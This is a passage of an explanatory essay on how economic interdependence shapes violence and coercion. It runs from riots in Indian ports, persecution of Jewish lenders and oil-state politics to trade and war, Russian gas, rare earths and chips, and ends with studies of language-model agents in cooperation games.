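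Surat, a major port in western India, is one of his examples. Many of its Muslims are Bohras, descendants of Hindus who converted in the eleventh century and became traders. They often sell goods that caste Hindus traditionally avoided selling, such as hardware, and they pay for clinics that also treat their neighbours. Hindus and Muslims in Surat therefore continued to need each other to some extent, even as the trades changed. In Ahmedabad, less than 140 miles away, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen had competed for the same wealthy patrons. About an eighth of the people in each city are Muslim, but in 2002 newspapers called Surat an "oasis of peace", while rioting in Ahmedabad lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people.

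The effect was larger in ports that had spent less time under Muslim rulers, who had their own reasons to protect Muslims. This suggests that local arrangements mattered most where the state offered little protection. These arrangements weakened over time. Medieval ports still had about half as many riots as similar towns between 1950 and 1995, but most of the ports had had at least one by 1995.

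### Moneylenders after the Reformation

In India, much of the restraint survived after the trade disappeared, but the Reformation in Germany is a less hopeful case. The medieval Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest but tolerated it from Jews, and lending became the main occupation of Jews in German cities. After 1517, Protestant rulers increasingly allowed Christians to lend as well. This made Jewish lenders easier to replace in Protestant cities, while the ban remained in Catholic ones.

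Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that the likelihood of persecution of Jews rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones after the Reformation. For 1,298 cities, they recorded whether people had killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700, which happened in 13 per cent of cases. They compared changes over time because some cities may always have been more hostile than others. Persecution declined steadily in Catholic cities but increased in Protestant cities during the sixteenth century. Trends in persecution in the two groups had not been diverging before 1500.

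But Martin Luther's influence could explain the shift, since he urged his followers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews. Becker and Pascali therefore compared cities that specialised in trade, where credit mattered more, with other cities. Protestants everywhere could hear Luther's message, but the shift was more than twice as large in trade cities by one measure and more than six times as large by another. It was also larger where Jews had worked as lenders before the Reformation. This is good evidence that replaceability mattered, but it doesn't rule out Luther's influence, because he specifically attacked moneylending and his readers may have been angriest in cities where Jews lent money.

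Being hard to replace had not kept Jews safe before the Reformation either. Mobs massacred them during the Black Death of 1348–50, when the ban on lending by Christians was firmly in place. Rulers charged Jews special taxes for protection, so they had a reason to let poorer townspeople attack Jews occasionally and then charge more. Rulers who expelled Jews often invited them back a few years later.

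### When debts can't wait

The Russian Empire required most Jews to live in a western region, where many worked as moneylenders and grain traders. Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2020) compared the timing and location of pogroms there with harvests, political upheavals and the jobs that Jews held in each area. Pogroms broke out when crop failures coincided with political turmoil, but not after crop failures alone, and they happened where Jews dominated lending and the grain trade.

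Bad harvests led to violence against Jews during political turmoil but not in quiet years, and the violence depended on which jobs Jews held. This suggests that peasants weren't simply blaming Jews for every misfortune. Grosfeld and her colleagues propose that lenders and traders normally provided a kind of insurance. Suppose a farmer owes 10 and can't pay after a bad harvest. If the lender can expect 12 by waiting a year, he waits, and the farmer keeps a lender he will need again. If there is an even chance that a revolution will wipe out the debt, waiting is worth only 6, so the lender demands his 10 now. The farmer can't pay and expects no further loans, so he has much less to lose if a mob burns the lender's house and account books.

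The same change leads a patient ruler to steal when he expects to lose power. It also shows why lenders are in a weaker position than Jha's shippers. Customers who kill a lender may get rid of their debts, but they would gain little by killing a shipper.

The explanation fits the pattern well, but the study covers only a few periods of turmoil, though it includes thousands of places. Most of the pogroms came in three waves, around 1881, 1905 and the civil war after 1917. Police and soldiers were also less able or willing to stop violence at those times, so a breakdown of order could explain much of the timing. It would not explain why the lenders' and grain traders' districts suffered most.

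### Learning what a conflict costs

Voters may not know what a long conflict costs them. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested whether owning stocks would change how Israeli voters thought about the conflict with the Palestinians. Six weeks before the 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish voters to receive stocks, or vouchers to buy them, worth $50 or $100. Some had Israeli stocks and others had Palestinian ones. Participants followed the prices and could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week.

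Parties that favoured restarting peace talks won 30.9 per cent of the vote among people assigned to receive stocks or vouchers and 24.8 per cent among the rest. Parties sceptical of talks won 31.2 per cent in the first group and 35.8 per cent in the second. The difference in support for pro-talks parties is fairly clear, but the difference for sceptical parties is borderline and could be due to chance. Participants answered the political questions in separate surveys, and only one mentioned the election when asked what the researchers could learn from the investment study.

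Jha and Shayo had a third of the investors sell everything before election day, and the effect on them was at least as strong. This suggests that the investors did not support peace only to profit from the rise in stock prices that peace talks tend to bring. They had also come to think that peace would do more for Israel's economy, and they paid somewhat more attention to economic issues. These two changes account for about 30 per cent of their greater support for peace initiatives. The effect on how people intended to vote was still there a year later.

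The experiment therefore hardly changed anyone's stake. Investors seem to have become more aware of a stake they already had through their country's economy, which fits Stewart and colleagues' argument that people often underestimate how much they have in common with a rival. It is harder to say whether investors judged that stake more accurately, since nobody knows what a peace agreement would have brought. Voting for negotiations is a much smaller step than refusing to join a riot, and the study included voters on only one side of the conflict.

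### Workers whom employers needed

Until 1875, a British worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison, while an employer who broke the contract faced only a civil claim. Courts heard roughly 10,000 such prosecutions a year in the period that Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman (2013) studied. They found that when the price of the local product rose in textile, iron and coal districts, for reasons that local employers didn't control, employers needed more labour and prosecutions went up.

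When the price of a product rises, the workers who make it have more reason to leave, because other employers will pay more. An employer who pays 10 when a nearby mill offers 13 can match the offer or threaten the worker with prison. A greater need for labour can therefore lead to more coercion, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties for leaving, wages rose more in the counties where prosecutions had been common, and they followed the demand for labour more closely.

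More prosecutions may not mean that employers became harsher. If twice as many workers break their contracts and employers prosecute the same proportion, the number of prosecutions doubles. Naidu and Yuchtman also think that some workers got something in return. A worker who can't leave in a good year can promise to accept lower pay that year in exchange for steadier pay in a bad one, so part of the lower wage may have paid for insurance against bad years. Workers evidently didn't think this bargain was worth keeping, because trade unions campaigned against the law. They succeeded a few years after many working men in the towns had gained the vote.

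Employers can also hold wages down by making it harder for workers to support themselves in other ways. When slavery ended in the British Caribbean in 1838, sugar planters had to hire people who might prefer to farm small plots of their own. A worker who can make 10 from a plot won't cut cane for 7, but he will if the planters persuade the government to evict people from unclaimed land and he can then make only 6.

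Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler (2020) studied 14 British sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913. Sugar became cheaper as European farmers grew more beet, and planters lost power faster in some colonies than in others. Where they lost it faster, fewer people went to prison, and farm wages rose even though plantations employed fewer people. Wages probably rose because weaker planters could no longer stop people from earning a living elsewhere. If employers had simply been competing for labour, the decline of the main industry should have lowered wages.

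Fourteen colonies is a small sample, and other things changed as sugar declined. New crops, for instance, could also have raised wages, but the fall in imprisonment is hard to explain that way. The planters had depended on their workers throughout, and had used their influence to keep the workers even more dependent on them.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Mancur Olson's stationary bandit leaves his subjects something because he lives off what they produce. But a government that owns oil wells can pay its officials and soldiers even if most of the population produces nothing. In a 2001 study, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support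 and pay for larger security forces. It may also make a country richer without moving people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise.

Oil states might have been undemocratic even without oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that for some countries went back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Venezuela had been a major oil exporter for decades when it became a democracy in 1958.

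In a 2014 reply, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so governments still had to find money elsewhere. Then many governments took over the industry. The finding therefore fits the theory, which concerns the government's income rather than the oil in the ground. But Ross and Andersen divided the period after seeing the earlier result, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

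Kevin Tsui's 2011 study avoids some of these problems by using the size of oil discoveries, which depends largely on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 points lower on a 100-point scale of democracy after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. In a 2014 reassessment, David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark found that resource income makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no appreciable effect on countries that are already democracies. Norway, which had long-established elections and courts when it found oil, is the best-known example of such a democracy. Oil money probably helps autocrats stay in power, but there is little evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

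### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply the comparison to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then replace more senior staff until AI systems do most of the work. Companies and governments would then get their income from AI, much as an oil state does from oil. They would have less reason to pay for schools, health care or roads, and people who no longer had work to withhold would have little power to demand these services.

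If a government receives half of any extra income in tax, a school that costs 10 and raises earnings by 24 brings in 12 in tax, so even a selfish ruler would build it. If AI can do most of the jobs its pupils would have trained for, the same school might raise earnings by only 6 and bring in 3, so the ruler could stop building schools without becoming any crueller.

Kulveit and colleagues also compare automated economies to oil states. Drago and Laine put more weight on who controls the AI. They therefore propose technical defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less excuse to concentrate control, and AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. They would also strengthen democratic institutions while ordinary people still have influence.

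The oil comparison supports only part of this argument. Oil money adds to a government's income without destroying jobs, so people in oil states can still work and in many cases pay some tax. Widespread automation would remove that work, which makes the danger greater than the oil evidence suggests. Oil states also need human soldiers and police, whom AI systems might one day replace.

More reassuringly, an AI company needs customers, at least until it can sell mostly to other automated firms, whereas a few oil wells can support a government whatever happens to everyone else. Oil states can also treat their citizens generously. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and government jobs, but offers far less to the foreign workers who do much of the labour. If Drago and Laine are right, the people most at risk may therefore be those who cannot vote in the countries where AI companies pay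 their taxes. Their own governments could lose the revenue from their work without gaining any from AI, and would have nothing like Kuwait's oil revenue to share.

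## Trade, war and coercion between states

A government could stop a crowd from attacking its moneylenders, but states have no government above them. A state that wants to invade another has to fear only what its victim and the victim's allies might do, and what it would lose through the war itself, including trade.

### Does conquest pay?

Before 1914, many Europeans believed that a strong country could grow rich by taking territory and trade from weaker ones. Angell (1910), in *The Great Illusion*, argued that this was no longer true, because the wealth of an industrial country rested on credit and contracts. If Germany conquered Britain and confiscated its ships, shares and mines, the collapse of credit in London would spread to Berlin, and Germany would lose more than it had taken. If Germany left private property alone to avoid this, the British would still own it. When Germany annexed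 Alsace in 1871, no individual German gained any Alsatian property as spoils. Angell also pointed out that Belgium, with little military power, could borrow more cheaply than Germany. Belgian 3 per cent bonds sold for 96 and German ones for 82.

Many readers thought Angell was calling war impossible. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* finds that his argument is still widely misstated this way. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill mocked people who had called the danger of war an illusion. Angell replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits". He thought war would remain likely as long as governments believed it benefited them.

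The First World War killed about nine million soldiers and left even the winners deep in debt, which supports Angell's view of the damage war does. But it refutes the stronger idea that heavy trade is enough to keep the peace, and it suggests that governments don't easily see what they stand to lose, or don't care enough about it. Angell's theory is still hard to test against the outbreak of any war, because he could always blame the war on someone's false beliefs.

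Angell's claim that exacting tribute from a conquered people had become economically impossible is easier to test. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman showed that conquerors of industrial countries had collected a great deal. In 1943, occupied France paid Germany more than a third of French national output. Germany took most of this through payments from the French state, which left French factories and farms working, much as Olson's stationary bandit would. Angell was right that plunder destroys wealth, but he underestimated how much a conqueror can take without plundering. Germany still lost far more in the war than it took from France.

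The outbreak of war in 1914 may not be a fair test of whether trade prevents war. Interdependence in Europe was higher before the First World War than just after it, according to Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, and Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. But the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until a tariff war that began in 1906 pushed Serbia to find other buyers. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the states that started the war depended little on each other, and that alliances then drew in states that traded heavily with one another. If they are right, trade may have discouraged Britain and Germany from starting a war with each other, but it did not keep them out of a war that others had started.

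### Counting disputes

A single war can't show whether trade usually makes war less likely, so since the 1980s political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states year by year. France and Germany in 1960 count as one observation, and in 1961 as another. For each observation, researchers record whether the two states had a militarised dispute, in which one threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. These disputes include both naval shows of force and full-scale wars.

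Researchers then need a measure of dependence. *The Liberal Peace* (Oneal, Oneal and colleagues, 1996) based its measure on how much the trade between two states matters to their economies. In the usual version, researchers divide each state's trade with the other by its national income and take the lower figure, because the state with less to lose is freer to attack. If the trade between them equals 6 per cent of one state's income and 1 per cent of the other's, the pair scores 1 per cent. Finally, researchers adjust for other things that affect both trade and conflict, such as distance, alliances, military strength and democracy.

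In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) studied the years from 1885 to 1992 and found fewer disputes between states that traded more, both during the Cold War and in the decades before it. In their 2001 book *Triangulating Peace*, they estimated that raising a pair's dependence by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pairs, lowered its yearly risk of a dispute by roughly 40 per cent, for example from 3 per cent to a little under 2 per cent.

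These data lack trade figures for most pairs of states that fought in the Korean, Vietnam and Arab–Israeli wars. Oneal and Russett argue that this probably makes trade look less peaceful than it is, because most of those enemies didn't trade. But the data also count only disputes between recognised states, which could make trade look more peaceful than it is. They omit colonial wars and covert operations, so the trading empires that Kant condemned could appear peaceful while conquering people who had no recognised state.

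### Why the answers differ

In 1996, Katherine Barbieri reported the opposite result, finding that closely linked pairs of states had more militarised disputes between 1870 and 1938. One reason is that she measured trade with a partner as a share of each state's total trade, not of its income, so a pair could count as closely linked even if their trade was small relative to both incomes.

| | Total trade | Trade with neighbour | Share of total trade | Share of income |
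|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed economy | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Open economy | 80 | 8 | 10% | 8% |

The closed economy is much more dependent on its neighbour than the open economy is by Barbieri's measure, but much less dependent by Oneal and Russett's. Trade as a share of income seems the better guide to how much a country would lose overall, although it indicates little about how quickly the country could replace what it had lost.

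Barbieri also didn't adjust for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and have more to fight about, so a study that ignores distance can make trade appear to cause conflict. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, answered her by rerunning their critics' tests on data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

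Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker raised another challenge in 1998. When they adjusted for how long each pair of countries had been at peace, the apparent effect of trade disappeared. Whether that adjustment is right depends on what caused the peace. If decades of trade kept two countries at peace, the adjustment removes part of trade's effect. But if they began trading because they were already at peace, omitting it overstates that effect. Oneal and Russett doubt that anyone can fully separate these two explanations.

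War reduces trade. Capoani, Shnaider and Martini (2026), in *How War Distorts International Trade*, compared European trade in 2019 and 2023 and found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made some trading relationships collapse and pushed others towards safer regions. Data from 2023 alone could therefore make low trade look like a cause of the war when it was a result.

Researchers have tried to address this by estimating both effects at once. Using this approach, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny found in 2004 that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that this result came from adjusting too little for the countries' sizes and the distance between them, and that with better adjustments, trade and conflict each reduced the other. Oneal and Russett had also compared each pair of countries only with itself over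 time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between pairs, such as a shared culture. More trade still went with fewer disputes, though the evidence was weaker. Trade between two states probably lowers the risk that they will fight, but estimates of how much depend heavily on methodological choices like these.

Trade may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke found that states with open capital markets, which let money cross borders freely, had fewer disputes, and that trade no longer made much difference once he controlled for this. His explanation is that open markets make threats more informative. Any government can issue threats, so a neighbour normally learns little from one. But if investors pull their money out whenever a government threatens its neighbour, a government that keeps threatening shows that it cares enough about the issue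 to accept the economic loss. The neighbour can then judge what the government would fight over, and the two can settle without fighting.

This is plausible, but Gartzke took his measure from the International Monetary Fund's reports on its members, which did not include the Soviet Union. Countries with open capital markets were also mostly rich and, during the Cold War, mostly on the same side. Gartzke adjusted for wealth and for how similarly states voted at the United Nations, but voting is only a rough measure of shared interests.

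### When other partners can replace the trade

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) argue in *Make Trade Not War?* that more trade doesn't necessarily make the world more peaceful, even if trade between two countries makes each more careful with the other. A country that trades with everyone can more easily do without any one partner.

In their model, two countries have a dispute and would both do better to settle it. Each knows more than the other about how well it would do in a war, such as how strong its army is and how much its people would endure, so each has a reason to exaggerate its chances in order to get better terms. When a war would cost a lot, neither wants to risk exaggerating too much. When it would cost little, both push harder and the talks fail more often. The chance that they settle is

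*L*² ÷ (4*V*² × *W*₁ × *W*₂),

where *L* is what the two would lose in total through war, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are what each could expect to have after one, and *V* measures how much each knows that the other doesn't.

If each state would have 90 after a war, *V* is 0.1 and a war would cost the two 15 between them, they would settle 69 per cent of the time. If they could turn to other trading partners, so that a war cost them only 10, they would settle 31 per cent of the time. Peace would still be better for both, but a dispute would be more than twice as likely to end in fighting. Other trading partners have the same effect here as a second seal-maker has on the pump company's treatment of the workshop, except that neither state wants to fight.

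The argument works only if fighting destroys trade between the two countries without ruining their trade with others. Martin and colleagues found that this was largely true between 1950 and 2000. A military conflict cut trade between the two sides by more than 35 per cent, which took about 17 years to recover. The effect on their exports to other countries was too small to detect, and their imports from other countries fell by at most about 5 per cent.

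Martin and colleagues then compared how often pairs of countries fought, using trade from four years earlier so that an approaching conflict was less likely to have affected it. In their simplest comparison of neighbours less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the coefficients imply that doubling trade between two countries lowered the odds of a conflict by about 8 per cent, while doubling their trade with everyone else raised the odds by about 21 per cent. Both kinds of trade had grown over the 30 years before the study, and they estimate that the net effect raised the risk of conflict between such countries by around 20 per cent. With a yearly risk of about 5 per cent, that is roughly one extra conflict a year for every 100 pairs. They found very little effect on countries further apart.

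The evidence that openness to global trade makes conflict between two countries more likely is stronger than the evidence that trade between them makes it less likely. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with its own past, openness to the rest of the world was still associated with more conflict, but trade between the two had no clear effect. They attribute this partly to poor trade records for countries at war, and they found both effects again with other methods. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) found that a country's total trade also promoted peace. It covered only 1950 to 1985 and only politically relevant pairs, which are mostly neighbours and pairs that include a major power, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

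Martin and colleagues also expect global trade to make very large wars less likely, because a country that fought most of its trading partners at once would have few left to trade with. If they are right, global trade reduces the already small risk of a world war but increases the risk of local wars.

Other partners can make a country dispensable, but they can also protect it. In a 2015 paper on alliances and trade, Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei studied which networks of alliances would leave no country open to a successful attack. When countries formed alliances only for defence, almost no such network was stable, because countries saved money by dropping allies they didn't currently need, which left some country exposed to attack. Trade gave allies a reason to stay together. A trading partner with a stake in the victim may therefore come to its defence, even if the attacker has no such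 stake.

Jackson and Nei report that the yearly number of wars per pair of countries from 1950 to 2000 was about a tenth of what it had been from 1820 to 1949. Trade and lasting alliances both grew after 1950, but so did the numbers of nuclear weapons and countries. Doubling the number of countries roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and most of the new pairs are far apart with nothing to fight about. The fall in wars per pair is therefore weak evidence for their explanation based on trade and alliances, though their model is a useful correction to one that considers only what the two rivals would lose.

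### What a state expects to lose anyway

Trade gives a country little reason to keep the peace if the country is about to lose that trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland made this idea central to *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence on trade makes a state peaceful if it expects the trade to continue, but dangerous if it expects to be cut off from it.

Suppose a state gains 50 from trade compared with supporting itself, but would end up 50 worse off than a self-sufficient state if its partners stopped trading, because it has let its own industries close. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50, or 40. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent, peace is worth −30, and it would prefer a war of conquest that it valued at −10. At the same 20 per cent chance, a state that could gain or lose only 5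 would value peace at −3 and stay out of the war, so pessimism about trade is most dangerous in the state that depends most on others.

Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's theory well. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But the United States had imposed the embargo because Japan was already waging war in China and had moved troops into southern Indochina, so the theory better explains why Japan widened the war than why it began one. Testing the theory also requires historians to work out what leaders expected, often from documents they wrote to justify themselves.

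### Power from unequal trade

States that depend on each other can harm each other without fighting. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman showed how a large country could use trade to control smaller ones. By 1938, Germany took nearly 60 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, while trade with Bulgaria made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Germany often paid well, and exporters who had come to rely on German buyers urged their own governments to stay on good terms with Berlin. Germany could get its way because stopping the trade would have ruined many Bulgarians and hardly affected Germans. This fits Emerson's idea that one side's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it.

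Hirschman thought a country's dependence was determined by how easily it could find other buyers and sellers, but he could measure it only with trade figures. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) try to calculate this substitution directly. They use a table of what 50 industries in 80 economies bought from one another in 2022, and simulate cutting trade between each pair of economies. Firms try to get the same goods from their existing suppliers elsewhere and to sell more to their existing buyers. Prices don't change, about 10 per cent of the banned trade continues illegally or through loopholes, and firms fail to replace 30 per cent of the rest. A factory short of one input can't make up for it with more of another, so the losses spread to its customers.

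| Trade cut between | First economy loses | Second economy loses |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Germany and Russia | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Japan and China | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Canada and the United States | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Mexico and the United States | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Vietnam and China | 11.5% | 0.4% |

In the median pair of economies, one side loses 4.4 times as large a share of its total activity as the other, and only one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States loses a smaller share than its partner in all 79 of its relationships, and China does in all but one of its own. Most of the imbalance comes from size, because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. Running a trade deficit makes almost no difference.

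The sizes of these losses depend on the assumed 30 per cent that firms fail to replace. The imbalances are more reliable, because the same side remained stronger in at least 99 per cent of pairs when Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied their assumptions.

A country that can do more damage doesn't always get what it wants. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 cases of economic sanctions since the First World War and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. That share may understate the power of trade, since the cases leave out countries that gave in to a threat before sanctions began. Governments that fear for their survival will accept losses they would never accept in a tariff dispute.

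### Chokepoints

Total trade can be a poor guide to where a country is vulnerable. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out that many global networks run through a few central points. Most banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian messaging company, and a large share of international payments passes through banks in New York. A government with legal authority over such a point can watch what passes through it or deny others access. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union rules, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

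A chokepoint lets a government do serious damage without sending soldiers, often with little harm to itself. The network's members joined because it was cheap and convenient, and joining benefited them but also made them easier to coerce. Farrell and Newman add that a government needs the right laws and agencies to use a chokepoint. Their argument doesn't imply that networks make war more likely, since a state that can freeze a rival's bank accounts may have less need to fight it. The rival, however, may build its own network.

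### Russian gas

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after German governments had hoped for decades that buying Russian gas would give it a reason to keep the peace. In 2021, Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports, according to the European Commission.

Mutual dependence with the EU failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, but Ukraine was outside the relationship that was supposed to restrain Russia. That relationship could protect Ukraine only if Russia expected the EU to give up Russian gas after an invasion, which was hard to believe because the EU needed the gas. The EU banned Russian coal from August 2022 and most seaborne Russian oil from December, but it did not ban Russian pipeline gas at that time. The trade therefore restrained the EU at least as much as it restrained Russia.

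Ukraine once had more leverage over Russia, because about four-fifths of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine in 2009. Russia then opened pipelines under the Baltic in 2011 and the Black Sea in 2020, so by 2022 it had much less to lose from a break with Ukraine. It's hard to know how much this affected the decision to invade, which Vladimir Putin justified with claims about history and security.

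After the invasion, Russia used its gas exports to put pressure on the EU. It stopped supplies to Poland and Bulgaria on 27 April 2022 when they refused to pay in roubles, cut the flow to Germany in stages from June, and shut the main Baltic pipeline at the end of August. European gas prices passed €300 a megawatt-hour that month, more than ten times their level in early 2021. Capoani and colleagues cite average EU inflation of over 9 per cent in 2022.

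Russia's threat to cut off gas was weaker than it had looked. Germany had bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and some industrialists had predicted a collapse without it. In March 2022, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that losing Russian energy at once would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of its national income. Households and factories used less gas, Norway and the United States supplied more, and EU governments kept arming Ukraine. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, lost most of its European market and in 2023 made its first annual loss since 1999.

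The Council of the EU estimates that Russia's share of the bloc's gas imports had fallen to about 13 per cent by 2025. In January 2026, the Council adopted a law to end imports of Russian liquefied gas from the start of 2027 and of pipeline gas later that year. Russia could make full use of its gas supplies to coerce its customers only once, because they then found other suppliers.

Russian gas continued to cross Ukraine until 1 January 2025, when the contract ran out. For almost three years, Russia bombed Ukraine while paying it to carry gas, so the dependence did more to protect the pipeline than to protect the country. Mariya Grinberg, who studies trade between enemies, has found that states at war often allow such trade when they need the income and don't expect the goods to help the other side on the battlefield soon. If leaders expect some trade to survive a war, they have less reason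 to avoid one than Martin and colleagues' model assumes.

### Rare earths and chips

The United States and China each supply something the other can't easily replace. Companies in the United States and allied countries control the design and manufacture of the most advanced computer chips, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of these chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. The International Energy Agency estimates that China does about 90 per cent of the refining.

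On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Licences were slow to arrive, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of magnets. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in July when China agreed to approve more licences.

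The pattern repeated that autumn. In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to license some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October, he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest measures for a year. China kept the April controls but promised to license exports more freely.

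The usual measures of dependence would hardly have shown this. The US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds from all countries at $170 million in 2024, less than 0.001% of national income. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulation, the United States loses less than half as much as China from a complete break, but the simulation's table of 50 industries can't show that one factory depends on a few grams of dysprosium. The United States was probably stronger in a long contest over all trade, but China could stop particular American factories within weeks.

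In this case, the two governments harmed each other despite their dependence, which gave them the means to do it. Dependence also limited how far they went, because each could retaliate. This resembles the bargaining example in which the company and the workshop can each wreck the other, and neither gains by threatening. It doesn't show that dependence prevented a war, since neither side was close to starting one and both have nuclear weapons.

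China's April controls applied to every country, so European and Japanese carmakers ran short of magnets too, though they had no say in the quarrel. Smaller countries also had less to threaten China with. On 6 January 2026, after Japan's prime minister had said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone who might strengthen them. China had also held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. It supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's needs at the time, and after more than a decade of effort Japan had reduced that share only to about 60 per cent.

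The United States and China are each trying to depend less on the other. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry. Some American officials would rather keep Chinese companies buying American chips, so that they don't build their own. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, case by case. Chinese officials are evidently worried about relying on American chips, since they had already discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's weaker ones.

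A country loses much less from a break in trade if it prepares for one. Kancs (2025), in *European Defence Readiness*, simulated a complete end to Europe's trade with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and found that gradually reducing the riskiest imports beforehand cost less than adjusting after a sudden cut. A country that reduces such imports becomes harder to coerce. It also has less to lose by breaking with its supplier, and may come to expect that the supplier will soon have less to lose too.

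Taiwan's survival could depend on how much other states rely on its chips. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, and some Taiwanese hope that this "silicon shield" will deter a Chinese invasion or persuade the United States to resist one. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion, which will in time make Americans less dependent on factories in Taiwan. American export controls already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose if a war destroys the Taiwanese factories.

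## AI agents in experiments and in use

Researchers can rerun an experiment on AI agents with one sentence in the prompt changed, but they can't rerun a war with less trade. Most of these agents are large language models (LLMs), programs like the one behind ChatGPT that were trained to predict human writing and then to follow instructions. The researcher describes a game in words, and the model replies with a move.

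### Tying payoffs together

The most direct way to raise an agent's stake in its partner is to make the two share their earnings. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 2 more than it would by cooperating, and its partner earns 3 less. If each has to give the other 40 per cent of its earnings, the defector keeps only 1.2 of the extra 2 and receives 1.2 less from its partner, so it gains nothing by defecting.

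Richard Willis and colleagues (2025) used this kind of sharing with simulated agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In their games, an agent could take too much from a common resource or leave the others to maintain it. With enough sharing, the agents moved from selfish behaviour to behaviour that served the group. The stake condition predicts this result, but these agents learned only from their own rewards, which is close to what the condition assumes. Language models also learn from human writing, so they might behave differently.

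In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), two partners each chose one of nine positions, ranging from safe with small rewards to risky with large ones, and their results depended on the average of the two choices. The language models gave their partner's outcome a weight of 0.21 relative to their own, less than people did. They took some account of what the partner preferred, but showed no detectable tendency to return a concession. Cautious models moved further towards their partners than bold ones did, the reverse of what people do. Because neither partner could profit by harming the other, the experiment measured compromise and did not test whether the models would refrain from harm.

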